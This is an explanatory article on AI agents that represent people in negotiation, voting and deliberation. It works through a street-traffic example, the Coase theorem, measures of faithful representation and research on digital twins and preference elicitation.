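# AI representatives in bargaining, voting and deliberation

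## What an AI representative is and which problems it is meant to solve

An AI representative is a software agent that takes part in a negotiation or a collective decision in place of a person or group, called its principal. Lawyers, estate agents and members of parliament have long acted for principals. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that people delegate to them when they lack a skill or when delegation is more efficient. AI might lower the price. If a competent agent costs pennies, people can send one into disputes far too small for a lawyer and into meetings they would never attend.

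Suppose a delivery firm wants to drive its vans down a residential street because going around it costs an extra £12 a day. Three households live there. One has a child with asthma and would accept the vans for £5 a day. Another dislikes the noise and would want £2, and the third doesn't care. If the council bans the vans, the firm loses £12 a day to spare the residents £7 of harm. If the council allows them, the family whose child has asthma bears most of that harm and gets no compensation.

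If the firm instead pays for access, giving £6 a day to the family, £3 to the neighbour and £1 to the end house, it is £2 a day better off than under the ban, and each household is £1 better off. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change from which at least one person gains and nobody loses. The surplus of an agreement is the total value it creates for the parties compared with no agreement. Here it is £12 − £7 = £5 a day, and the payments only determine each party's share. If the detour cost the firm £6 instead of £12, no set of payments would satisfy everyone and the vans should go round, but a blanket rule treats both cases the same way.

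The example, without these numbers, comes from *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay that Krier, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in a personal capacity. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a research programme at ARIA, a British public funding agency, borrows the example from him. In both versions, the van's agent either pays the residents' agents for entry or finds another route.

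### Why the street has no such deal today

The most obvious problem is that the parties never find each other. The driver does not know which door the child lives behind, and the residents do not know that a van is coming. Even if they did, somebody would have to agree on terms and make sure the money was paid. Economists call the costs of finding the other parties, agreeing and enforcing the agreement transaction costs. For small harms, these costs outweigh everything else. ARIA remarks that nobody will draft a contract over two pence worth of pollution. The economist Ronald Coase argued that private bargains could replace many rules if these costs were low enough, and Krier adds that AI agents could make them so. The promise of an AI representative is easiest to believe here, because software can put the same question to three hundred households at once without anybody having to come to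 the door.

But people who have found each other may still hide what they want. Only the firm knows how much the shortcut is worth to it, and only each household knows how much quiet is worth to it. The others cannot check this private information, so the end house has a reason to exaggerate how much it minds. If all three households ask for £5, the firm would have to pay £15, so it drives round and the surplus is lost, even though each household's opening demand was sensible. Faster agents alone do not solve this, because agents can bluff too.

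A better mechanism might help. A mechanism is the set of rules that turns what participants say or do into an outcome, such as an auction, a vote or a bargaining procedure. It is incentive-compatible when it is in each participant's interest to report their true preferences. Krier sketches a mechanism for homeowners who face a property developer. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest sum she would accept, and software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that homeowners do best to be honest, because an inflated figure can prevent the deal but cannot raise the payout, which is the same clearing price for everyone. The claim about the payout is doubtful, because it is hard to calculate a price from the homeowners' figures that no single figure can raise.

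Suppose the firm and the residents settle on honest terms. The firm promises to pay at the end of the month and keep its vans away after eight in the evening. The residents still have little reason to believe it, because going to court would cost more than a year of fees. They need a credible commitment, a promise they have reason to expect the firm to keep. Krier suggests automatic escrow (a third party holds the money until both sides have performed) and reputation systems, backed by the courts. ARIA wants to fund cryptography and secure hardware that could let an agent bind itself to a future action in a way others can verify.

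Another problem, separate from search, secrecy and trust, is that some outcomes bind the whole street at once, such as whether the council puts in bollards. To choose, the residents need a social choice rule, which turns many people's preferences into one collective decision, and they may not agree on one. A majority vote among the households brings in the bollards, two to nothing with one abstention, and loses £5 a day. Bidding keeps the £5, but it weighs wishes by money, so a poor family with a sick child can lose to a firm in a hurry. Krier would use willingness to pay for commercial matters such as delivery routes, and equal votes for matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open which kind of matter the traffic on this street is, and who decides.

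### Advisors, mediators and simulations

People use the word "agent" for several jobs that software can do in such a dispute. These jobs differ in whom the software serves and whose decisions take effect.

An advisor leaves the decision with the person. It tells the mother of the asthmatic child what other streets have charged and suggests asking for £6, but she decides whether to send the offer. A mediator serves all sides at once, without favouring any of them. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that collects written opinions from three to five people on a disputed question, drafts a consensus statement, takes each person's criticism and writes a revised version. A simulation predicts what people would do but doesn't act for them. The delivery firm could build models of the three households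 from survey data and learn roughly what they would accept, without telling them.

An AI representative acts for one side, and its actions count as that side's own. For example, if it accepts £6 on a family's behalf, the family has accepted that amount.

These categories overlap, because any representative contains something like a simulation. It has to predict what its principal would want in a situation the two never discussed. Jarrett and colleagues define digital representation as a kind of simulation: a model represents a person well if the decision process yields equivalent outcomes with the model in that person's place. This equivalence is worth measuring, but it leaves out whether the person ever agreed to the arrangement. Low and Duys (2026) stress this missing element in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. They built Habermolt, a public platform on which AI representatives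 deliberate for absent people, and they criticize simulations of citizens for giving the real ones no point at which to step in and make corrections. They also accept a concern that applies to their own system, that an agent may predict a person's wishes correctly and still have no authority from her to act on them.

On the other side, there is no sharp line between a representative and an advisor. An agent that asks about every step is in effect an advisor. The Collective Intelligence Project, a group that tests how well AI models stand in for people, uses the term "delegated discretion" and says the agent needs a way to decide when to act alone and when to go back and ask. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) treats the practical choice between an advisor, a coach and a delegate in multi-party negotiation as a trade-off.

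### From proxy bids to language models

Online auctions gave ordinary buyers a very simple representative. A buyer on eBay enters the highest price she is willing to pay. According to eBay's *Automatic bidding*, the site then bids for her in small steps, just enough to keep her in the lead and never above her limit. O'Reilly's *Bidding on eBay* calls this proxy bidding and notes that the limit stays secret from the other bidders. If she enters £50 and her keenest rival stops at £30, she pays a little over £30. Entering £40 would have saved her nothing, and entering £25 would have lost her an item she valued at £50. So she may as well enter her true limit (leaving aside complications such as a similar item on sale next week), which makes proxy bidding about the simplest example of an incentive-compatible mechanism. It works so well partly because the proxy needs only one number to represent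 the buyer.

Bargaining over a phone contract or a household's electricity involves many numbers and a fair amount of judgment, and researchers in automated negotiation have worked for decades on agents for such tasks. In *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) found that truly autonomous negotiators had rarely been used in the real world. The field had split into three kinds of system. Support systems helped people negotiate but left the decisions to them. Trading bots, including programs that place last-moment bids on eBay, ran without supervision but followed simple fixed rules. The agents that researchers entered in annual competitions made judgments about their opponents, but the researchers usually specified the agents' preferences in advance.

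That last habit takes the hardest part of representing a person out of the experiment. Baarslag and colleagues point out that real users tire of questions, often cannot state their preferences, and change them when somebody presents the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain. Learning people's preferences without tiring them had been on the field's agenda since 2001, and sixteen years later they judged the problem still mostly unaddressed.

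Around 2018 several people extended the idea from markets to politics. One line of work began with driverless cars. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) asked how a car with failed brakes should choose between two terrible outcomes. They proposed holding a vote based on people's predicted preferences, so that the public need not be asked each time. People first compare pairs of accidents. An algorithm learns a model of each person's preferences from the answers, and a further step merges the models into one summary. When a dilemma comes up, the system uses the summary to predict how people would rank the options, then applies a voting rule. The team had about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website.

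In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) named the approach and applied it to a gentler problem, in which a charity must decide which food pantry or housing authority should get each incoming donation. The researchers collected about 100 comparisons from each of the donors, recipients, volunteers and employees who served as voters. The resulting models correctly predicted a person's choice between two recipients about 90% of the time. Because there were few voters and no split-second deadline, the researchers could skip the summary and let the individual models vote on every donation. In the terms used above, these virtual voters are closer to simulations than to representatives, since the procedure gives voters no way to instruct or overrule their models. Systems of this family also predict preferences only over a fixed set of alternatives and generate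 no new ones, as *Generative Social Choice* (2023) notes, whereas a negotiator spends much of its time thinking up new ones.

The physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a digital twin that predicts how she would vote on a bill before parliament. She could choose its algorithm from an open marketplace and correct it when it predicted wrongly. Hidalgo dates this idea, which he calls augmented democracy, to a conversation in Santiago de Chile in January 2018, and he presented it at the TED conference that year. In *Augmented Democracy*, he argues that direct democracy fails for lack of attention and that better voting websites will not fix this. When Madrid let its citizens decide online how to spend tens of millions of euros, only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. Hidalgo wanted the first experiments to be unofficial and non-binding, and he conceded that the technology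 was not ready.

*Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) goes further, though only as a proposal. It describes "voting avatars" that debate and vote for each citizen with the approval of a central voting authority. Most days the citizen ignores the agenda and the avatar acts without her. She votes directly a few times a month to train it, and argues with it when it makes a choice she finds odd. The avatar is a representative in the full sense because its vote stands unless she steps in. Grandi asked whether people who had grown used to delegating their power as consumers would one day delegate their power as citizens too. The obstacles he listed were modelling a voter's views, securing her data, preventing the sale of votes, making the avatar's choices explainable, and settling the legal status of decisions made this way.

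Language models removed one obstacle that had stopped all earlier attempts, because a principal can now tell an agent what she wants in ordinary language, and the agent can use it to argue with other agents. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) applied Hidalgo's idea using six off-the-shelf models, fine-tuned on volunteers' choices between pairs of policy proposals, and found that they picked up differences between citizens that party allegiance alone would miss. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports growing interest in negotiation by language-model agents but few systematic studies of how a consumer's agent fares against a firm's. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect transaction costs to fall dramatically as agents search, negotiate and transact for people. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026),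 a thesis on digital twins, still opens with the old question of whether an agent can infer one person's preferences on proposals she has never seen.

### What has to be true

ARIA divides the task into alignment with the user's preferences, intelligence, and coordination with other agents, and believes that work on coordination can begin even with stupid and misaligned agents. As a way of dividing up research this may well be right. The residents of the street need all of it together, because a perfectly enforced bad deal is still a bad deal. For AI representatives to deliver what their advocates hope, six things have to hold:

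1. The representative is faithful. If a hurried interview has taught the family's agent that £2 will do, the agent will sell the child's air for £2, quickly and at scale.
2. Bargaining succeeds although each side keeps its values to itself, and it leaves enough of the surplus with the people whose agents are weaker.
3. Principals use their agents honestly. The end house may find that it pays to tell its agent to care deeply about diesel fumes, because the other agents will then give way.
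4. The parties keep their agreements, including those too small to take to court.
5. Where one decision must bind everyone, a sound rule combines the votes. Perfectly faithful agents that vote under a bad rule will faithfully produce a bad result.
6. People have authorised what their agents do in their name. The mother may be content with £6 and still object that nobody asked her whether her street was for sale.

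## Faithful representation: when an agent stands for what a person wants

Before the mother of the asthmatic child lets an agent bargain for her, she will want to know whether it does what she wants. This is hard to judge from how the agent writes, because it could write exactly as she does and still accept the wrong sum, or sound nothing like her and reach the deal she would have made herself.

### The same outcome, in any words

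Jarrett and colleagues judge a representative by whether the outcomes are worth as much to everybody, on average, as they would have been if the person had taken part herself. They contrast this with a clone, which has to respond to every situation exactly as she would. That standard is stricter than necessary, because most mechanisms ignore spelling, tone and many other details. A word-by-word comparison also misses how an imperfect clone's errors can grow. If the agent differs slightly from the person in the first round, everybody else responds to something slightly different in the second, and the gap can widen from there.

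To write this down, let $\pi^*$ be the way the people themselves would behave, $\tilde{\pi}$ the way the group behaves once agents replace some or all of them, and $\tau$ a mechanism. Behaviour and mechanism together produce an outcome $\omega$, and $Q(\omega)$ lists what that outcome is worth to each participant. The measure of misrepresentation is

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\; L\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*,\tau}\,Q(\omega),\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi},\tau}\,Q(\omega)\big)$$

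where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance and $L$ is some measure of the distance between the two lists. In words, work out the average payoffs with the people and with the agents, and take the largest difference that turns up in any of the mechanisms under consideration. Zero means perfect representation. A perfect clone always scores zero, but so does an agent that differs from the person only in ways that affect nobody's payoff.

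The definition has some odd consequences. If the council decides by tossing a coin, every agent represents everybody perfectly, because nothing anyone says affects the outcome. If the mother is shy and would have settled for £5, but her agent gets £7, the extra £2 counts as misrepresentation, even though she is better off. People who hire a lawyer usually hope for a better result than they would get themselves. The definition suits simulation better than advocacy, and Jarrett and colleagues say explicitly that they do not propose such agents as substitutes for human accountability in decisions.

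### An experiment with stand-in critics

Their experiment used the consensus procedure described earlier, with a language model as mediator. Agents took over only one step, writing the criticism of the mediator's draft statement. The data came from 1,662 debates among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom on contentious questions, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. The researchers set aside 330 debates for testing, so that no person or question in the test appeared in the training data.

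The researchers fine-tuned two language models from the Chinchilla family, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, training them further on examples to predict what each person had written. Each model received the question, the person's opinion on it, the draft statement, and the person's writing from other debates. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with the same models without fine-tuning.

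The researchers judged the agents' criticism by measuring the probability each model assigned to the person's real words, and by using PaLM 2, a much larger model, to compare it with the person's real criticism. They judged the outcome by running the mediator again with the agents' criticism in place of the people's. Another model then estimated how much each participant would agree with the new statement.

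Fine-tuned agents left the estimated agreement roughly unchanged, while untuned ones lowered it significantly. Larger models did better than smaller ones. When PaLM 2 compared the final statements, the gap to the human benchmark was 30% if the weakest agents replaced all the critics, but only 13% if one replaced a single critic. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to the mediator, which tends to disregard outlying criticism. This protects the group from one bad agent, but it also means that the person represented by that agent has little influence, which is part of why the agent scores well.

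The researchers also varied what the agents knew. A person's opinions and criticism from other debates helped most. Adding her age, region, party and income made hardly any difference, and agents given only demographic facts did much worse.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this success. The agents never had to work out what a person thought about the question, because she had already written it down for them. No participant saw what her agent wrote, although Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the most solid test. They first presented the work in 2023, and current models would probably write better criticism, but better models would not fix either gap in the design.

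### How the mechanism decides which errors matter

Suppose the residents can ban the vans, allow them during school hours, when the child is out, or allow them all day. The mother values these options at 10, 9 and 0. Her agent has learned that she dislikes the vans but not that she worries only about the child's exposure, so it estimates her values as 10, 2 and 0.

If the street's residents vote by ranking the options, the error is harmless because the mother and her agent both rank the ban first, school hours second and all day last.

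Now suppose the household bargains with the firm instead. If the talks fail, the council is equally likely to ban the vans or allow them all day. Failure is therefore worth 5 to the mother on average, and the agent also values it at 5. The firm offers to drive only during school hours. The mother would accept, because the offer is worth 9 to her, but the agent believes it is worth 2 and turns it down. She loses 4 points on average because of a mistake that no ranked ballot would have revealed.

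Other errors do more harm in a vote. An agent that believed her scores were 9, 10 and 0 would be wrong by only one point on two of the options, and it would accept the school-hours offer just as she would. But in a straight vote between the ban and school hours, it would vote for the one she likes less.

So it makes little sense to call an agent faithful without saying in which mechanisms. The formula above allows for this, because it takes the worst case over a chosen set of mechanisms. If the set contains only ranked ballots, the mother's agent scores zero, which is the best possible score, but adding bargaining makes the score much worse. Anyone who tests an agent before sending it to bargain needs to check how strongly it thinks the person it represents prefers one option to another, not just which option it thinks they prefer.

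### Finding out what a person wants

An interview lets people mention things nobody thought to ask about, such as when the child is at school. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Two hours is a long interview when only £5 a day is at stake, but most of it may be unnecessary. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the share of survey answers a model could predict fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

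Everyone who takes a survey answers the same questions, which makes the answers easy to compare, but a survey misses whatever its designers left out. Predictions from survey answers were as accurate overall as predictions from interviews, though they were better on attitudes and worse on background, work and religion. The public dataset *Twin-2K-500* (2025) contains answers to over 500 questions from each of more than 2,000 people, who took almost two and a half hours on average. A summary of the answers may be enough. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that a summary about a tenth as long as the full answers worked about as well.

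Learning from a person's past behaviour takes none of her time and shows the agent what she did when something was at stake. But what she did depended on what she could get as well as what she wanted. If she has always bought the cheapest electricity, an agent may conclude that she does not care where it comes from, when in fact she could not afford anything else. She may also not want to hand over her bank statements.

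People can easily compare two options, although the charity described earlier needed about 100 comparisons from each voter. When the outcomes are certain, these comparisons reveal only a ranking. To learn how strong a preference is, the agent has to ask questions that involve money or chance. It could ask the mother whether she would rather have vans during school hours or a coin toss between a ban and vans all day. She would choose school hours, and that one answer would have revealed the agent's mistake.

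How the agent words a question can change the answer. It could ask the mother how much she would accept to put up with the vans, or how much she would pay to keep them away. In textbook economics, the two figures should be close. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement*, re-examined 12 classic experiments on judgment and choice that the *Twin-2K-500* participants had taken part in. The gap between what people would accept and what they would pay was the largest effect, at 1.7 standard deviations. So the price the agent records for the household depends heavily on which question it asks, and also on whether the household seems entitled to quiet.

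Conversation has an influence of its own. In an experiment by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, 4,088 Americans chatted with one of six language models. Most of them discussed a policy topic, and the rest discussed travel. The policy chats lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people in them said that the chat had changed their views. Their answers moved by 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for questions of American politics, and by 1.30 points for questions about chatbots. Some of this is ordinary wobble, since people rarely give the same answer twice, but the policy chats moved views significantly more than the travel chats did. The researchers had asked the models to discuss, and had not asked them to persuade. A plain questionnaire would presumably do less. Still, an agent that gets to know its principal by talking to her may end up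 representing opinions that it helped to produce. (All of this assumes that she answers honestly, which is not always in her interest.)

### Why an agent cannot ask about everything

With three options, an agent can learn what a person wants by asking a few good questions. It gets harder when people care about combinations. A student may want the statistics course only if she also gets programming, and neither if they clash with her job. This is why people in a combinatorial auction bid on whole bundles. Twenty items can form 1,048,575 bundles, and each might have its own value.

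Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal (2006) studied how much information people must exchange to divide up a set of items in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices*. They proved that, for any procedure that always finds the allocation with the highest total value, this amount grows exponentially with the number of items in the worst case.

For example, suppose two people divide 20 items. Fewer than ten items are worth nothing to either person, and more than ten are worth 1. Each person values some sets of exactly ten at 1 and others at nothing, with no pattern. The total can reach 2 only if they split the items ten and ten and each person values their own half at 1. There are 184,756 ways to split the items ten and ten. If only one of them works, the pair may have to check nearly all of them, because the value of one set gives no clue to the value of another.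 Giving everything to one person avoids this search but yields a total of 1, half of what was possible. Nisan and Segal showed that even guaranteeing a better result than this takes an amount of communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

Two AI representatives could easily exchange 184,756 messages. But the values start out in people's heads, and if they follow no pattern, each person would first have to explain them to her agent set by set. Most real wishes do follow patterns, and a language model has learned many of them. If a student mentions that she works on Friday afternoons, the agent can rule out every timetable with a Friday afternoon class without asking about each one. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns a guarantee for all conceivable preferences, because an agent that fills in the gaps by guessing gives up that guarantee.

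Language-model proxies can considerably reduce the work of stating preferences. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), Huang, Lock and colleagues put a language model between bidders and a combinatorial auction so that bidders could describe what they wanted in ordinary language. Their best design reached approximately efficient outcomes with a fifth of the queries that a classical method needed. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), Soumalias and colleagues used a similar proxy to allocate courses to students. They report better allocations and less mental effort for participants, but say that careful tests, like those an earlier course allocation system went through, would be essential before any university adopted it.

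These proxies save the student the work of spelling out her preferences bundle by bundle. She still has to find out whether she would enjoy statistics. She also has to notice when the proxy has guessed wrong, which is difficult if she is using it to avoid looking through the bundles.

### Testing agents on named people

The most direct way to check an agent's guesses is to compare them with the person's own answers. Researchers do this with digital twins, language models that receive extensive information about one real person and answer questions as she would. In the 2024 version of their interview study, Park and colleagues reported that such models matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, about 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they took the survey again. Peng and colleagues note that a start-up based on that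 work has since raised $100 million.

The current revision of the study, which uses the recent model Claude Opus 5.5, makes it possible to interpret a percentage of this kind. Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again after two weeks and added several simple ways of guessing the answers.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
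| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Her other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Her interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twin therefore reaches 92% of people's own consistency. Always picking the most common answer, without knowing anything about the person, already reaches 75%. The twin closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency. This improvement reflects knowledge of individuals, and demographics supply almost none of it. A smaller model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions did better still, at 75.2%.

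The participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they divided sums with others or decided whether to trust and cooperate with them. The interviews and surveys did not make the twins more accurate in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for twins that knew only demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. The people themselves differed from their earlier choices by 0.21. The twins' choices were also closer than people's to those that earn the most money. These results matter for the street because haggling over van access is far more like these games than like a survey about religion and politics.

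Peng and colleagues ran a harder test, in which people from *Twin-2K-500* took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to the sharing of misinformation, and their twins answered the same questions. They scored accuracy by distance, so a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale gets 0.83. Full twins scored 0.748 and twins given only demographics scored 0.746, a difference that was not statistically significant. Models given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

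The personal information did help on another measure. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues checked whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins who gave higher answers. The average correlation was 0.20 for full twins and 0.15 for twins given only demographics. But 0.20 is weak, about the same as the correlation between people's height and their intelligence. The main results come from GPT-4.1, an older model, but other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

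The twins' errors were also systematic. The twins rated hiring by algorithm as more acceptable and targeted advertising as less intrusive than their human counterparts did, which should worry anyone who plans to send agents to negotiate about technology. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, though Park and colleagues found that this gap largely disappears when a twin is based on both an interview and a survey. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the people's did. Agents representing a whole street would probably sound more alike than the residents do, as agents on Habermolt do, and errors that all agents share do not cancel out in a vote.

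Twins can predict how a crowd will respond while predicting almost nothing about its individual members. In one of the 12 classic experiments that Wang and colleagues reanalysed, the wording of a problem changed people's choices, and it changed the twins' choices by a similar amount. But the correlation between how strongly each person responded and how strongly their twin did was 0.003. The median across the experiments was 0.028. Such twins would be of some use to the delivery firm, which only wants to predict how the street will react, but of no use to the mother.

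It may be impossible to predict from a personality test how a person will respond to a trick of wording, so Wang and colleagues added a study of how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where a person's party is directly relevant. Of the six models they tried, GPT-5.4 did best, with a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.19 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. In another family of models, the newer version did slightly worse than its predecessor.

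The optimistic and pessimistic results conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues mostly used a person's answers to predict their settled attitudes on related, familiar subjects. Peng and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues, mostly tried to predict how people would respond to something new. An agent based on a good interview with the mother can probably tell the council what she thinks of traffic. But if the firm makes an offer that nobody anticipated, the evidence gives her little reason to let the agent answer without asking her.

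### Stated wishes, considered wishes and interests

These tests all treat the person's own answer as the truth. The Collective Intelligence Project sets a similar standard in its Volitional Turing Test, which an agent passes if its principal cannot tell its decisions from her own. But an agent could aim at what the mother says she wants, at what she would want if she knew the facts and had time to think, or at what is good for her and her child. If she says she will accept £5 a day, but would refuse any sum if she had read about diesel exhaust and asthma, an agent that collects the £5 is following her stated wishes rather than what she would want if she were informed.

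The main advantage of relying on stated wishes is that the person can check whether the agent followed them. This gives the agent and the company behind it little room to introduce their own views, which might otherwise include biases like those Peng and colleagues found. The disadvantage is that people state wishes in a hurry or without the facts, and they change their minds. Participants in Park's study gave a different answer to about one question in five after two weeks.

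Considered wishes seem to combine the advantages of both, since they are still the person's own. The Collective Intelligence Project wants agents to model a person's goals and values as well as her preferences, because a preference based on a mistake can work against the goals it was meant to serve. The mother wants a healthy child more than she wants £5. But it is hard to find out what somebody would think after reflection. Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls as their standard. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

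Across 65 policy proposals, Hewitt and colleagues found that chatting with a language model tended to shift average opinion in the same direction as an earlier deliberative poll had, while chatting about travel did not. This is mildly reassuring about the models' influence. However, the polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together and the chats did not, perhaps because the models told people what they wanted to hear, though the researchers did not test this. The polls are also an imperfect standard, because somebody has to choose the briefing material and all the participants were American.

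An agent faces a more basic difficulty, because a deliberative poll shows how views change on average, and the mother's may change differently. If her agent claims to know what she would think after an evening with the medical evidence, the only way to check is to give her the evidence and ask her. She will then have stated her considered wishes herself, so the agent no longer needs to guess them.

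The case for representing a person's interests is strongest when the person cannot form or express a view. The child has more at stake in the traffic than anyone else on the street but won't be instructing an agent. The idea also has a respectable history for competent adults. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgment and betrays them if he gives it up to their opinion. But Burke's voters could see who was judging and could vote him out. If one company's model decides what is good for a million principals, a mistaken idea of the good life affects all of them at once.

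The choice of target also determines what counts as an error. Suppose the neighbour would let the vans through for £2 because the driver seems like a decent man, but her agent holds out for £4. The agent did well if judged by her bank balance, but she may feel that it misrepresented the kind of person she is.

For most adults, following their stated wishes seems the right default, provided the agent gives them the relevant facts before it asks. If the agent thinks a person's instructions will hurt her, it can say so and then leave the decision to her. Consulting her takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. That seems worthwhile on a matter like a child's asthma, but if someone offers to pay for a parcel van to pass once on a Tuesday, the agent can probably accept the money without asking her.

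## The argument that cheap bargaining could replace many rules

The most ambitious hope for AI representatives is that they would let people settle among themselves many of the conflicts that bans, curfews and planning laws now settle. If everyone on a street had an agent that accurately represented their wishes, the residents might hardly need the local council. This hope rests on an argument that Ronald Coase made in 1960, using cattle as his main example.

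### The Coase theorem

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to treating harm as something one party simply does to another. A confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door, but stopping it would hurt the confectioner. Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He believed most economists would tax the confectioner, make him pay damages or move him elsewhere. If bargaining cost nothing, he argued, the neighbours would reach the better outcome themselves, whichever of them the law favoured.

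In his main example, a farmer and a cattle-raiser work neighbouring land with no fence between them. Two steers destroy $3 of crops a year and three destroy $6. To complete the example, suppose the first two steers earn the cattle-raiser $5 each after his costs, leaving aside crop damage, and a third would earn only $2. If he is liable for the damage, he stops at two, because the third steer would cost him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, he would keep three if the farmer offered him nothing. But the farmer will pay up to $3 to be rid of the third steer, and the cattle-raiser will give it up for anything over $2, so they might agree on $2.50.

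| | Cattle-raiser liable | Cattle-raiser not liable |
|---|---|---|
| Steers kept | 2 | 2 |
| Cattle-raiser's gain | $7 | $12.50 |
| Farmer's loss | $0 | $5.50 |
| Total gain | $7 | $7 |

The law changes who gets the money but not how many cattle there are.

Bargaining can also do better than a rule that makes people pay for the damage they cause. In another of Coase's cases, a field yields a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to farm, and cattle eat $3 of the crop. With full compensation the farmer still makes $2, so he keeps planting, although the field produces only $9 of food at a cost of $10. The cattle-raiser would do better to pay him $2.50 to leave the field empty, which a court that only awarded damages would not arrange.

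The economist George Stigler named the Coase theorem in 1966, though Coase had not set out to prove a theorem. Economists have since stated it in dozens of ways, some of which contradict each other. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) offers a version he considers logically valid: if people are rational and transaction costs are zero, they will reach an efficient outcome however the law first distributes the rights. *Educating Alice* calls this efficiency claim the "weak" version of the theorem. The "strong" version adds that the outcome will be the same whoever starts with the rights.

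The strong version needs extra conditions. People must be able to pay what an outcome is worth to them, and an extra pound must do as much good for a rich person as for a poor one. One way to write the second condition is

$$u_i = A(y)\,x_i + B_i(y)$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s welfare, $x_i$ is what she has to spend on herself, and $y$ is the amount of harm, such as the number of vans. $A$ is the same for everybody, while $B_i$ can differ from person to person. Adding up everybody's welfare gives a sum that depends on how much money there is in total but not on who has it. Giving the rights to somebody else moves money around, so it leaves the best number of vans unchanged. Without this condition, the best number can depend on who is rich.

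Critics quoted by Medema have called the theorem a tautology. They have a point, because if "transaction costs" means whatever prevents a good deal, good deals always happen when transaction costs are zero. So we cannot use the theorem to predict what AI agents will achieve without specifying which obstacles they remove. Making searching and messaging easier, for instance, would not stop anyone from bluffing.

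Coase treated costless bargaining as a useful but unrealistic assumption. He spent about two-thirds of the article on the real world, where markets, firms and governments are all costly ways to coordinate, and he wanted economists to compare them case by case. AI makes bargaining cheaper, but it also makes governments cheaper to run. A council with good software could ban diesel vans from the streets where asthmatic children live just for the hours when the children are at home. The argument therefore has to show that cheap bargaining would work better than much better rules, which is harder than showing that it would work better than today's blunt ones.

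### Krier's case

Krier begins his essay by claiming that governments regulate many harms bluntly because the people involved would find it too hard to negotiate deals. When he lived in London, residents of his neighbourhood got cars banned from driving through at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and local shops. Some of those taxi journeys were surely worth more to the passengers than the quiet was to the residents, but nobody could tell which. Krier follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that no planner could know, because the knowledge is scattered among the people affected and only their choices reveal it.

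This explains some blunt rules but probably not all of them. Krier also mentions airlines that serve nuts to everyone because they cannot tell a dangerous allergy from a mild dislike. Passengers might exaggerate, and easier communication would not prevent that. Other rules are blunt because people like them that way. A reader commenting on the essay at the Cosmos Institute, its publisher, wrote that much of this pricing is already possible and that people hate it. If voters prefer a flat ban to a price on clean air, easier bargaining won't change their minds.

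Krier's next premise is that agents will remove most of the cost of bargaining. He suggests that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. He was more careful when he discussed the essay in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, an episode of Justified Posteriors, a podcast for economists. There he called cheap negotiation at scale "a big assumption". Another reader at the Cosmos Institute argued that bottlenecks appear as bargaining increases, and that firms will often have better uses for their computing power than haggling with each consumer.

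A van on even a modest route, crossing a hundred streets of thirty households each, would have to deal with 3,000 agents in a morning. The obvious remedy is for each street to publish a list of charges and revise it from time to time. Krier expects something similar, since he thinks agents would settle into stable arrangements to avoid constant renegotiation. But a published list of charges that binds everyone on the street is a rule. It would be more finely tuned than a ban, and the residents would write it instead of the council, but cheap bargaining would have improved the rules here more than replaced them.

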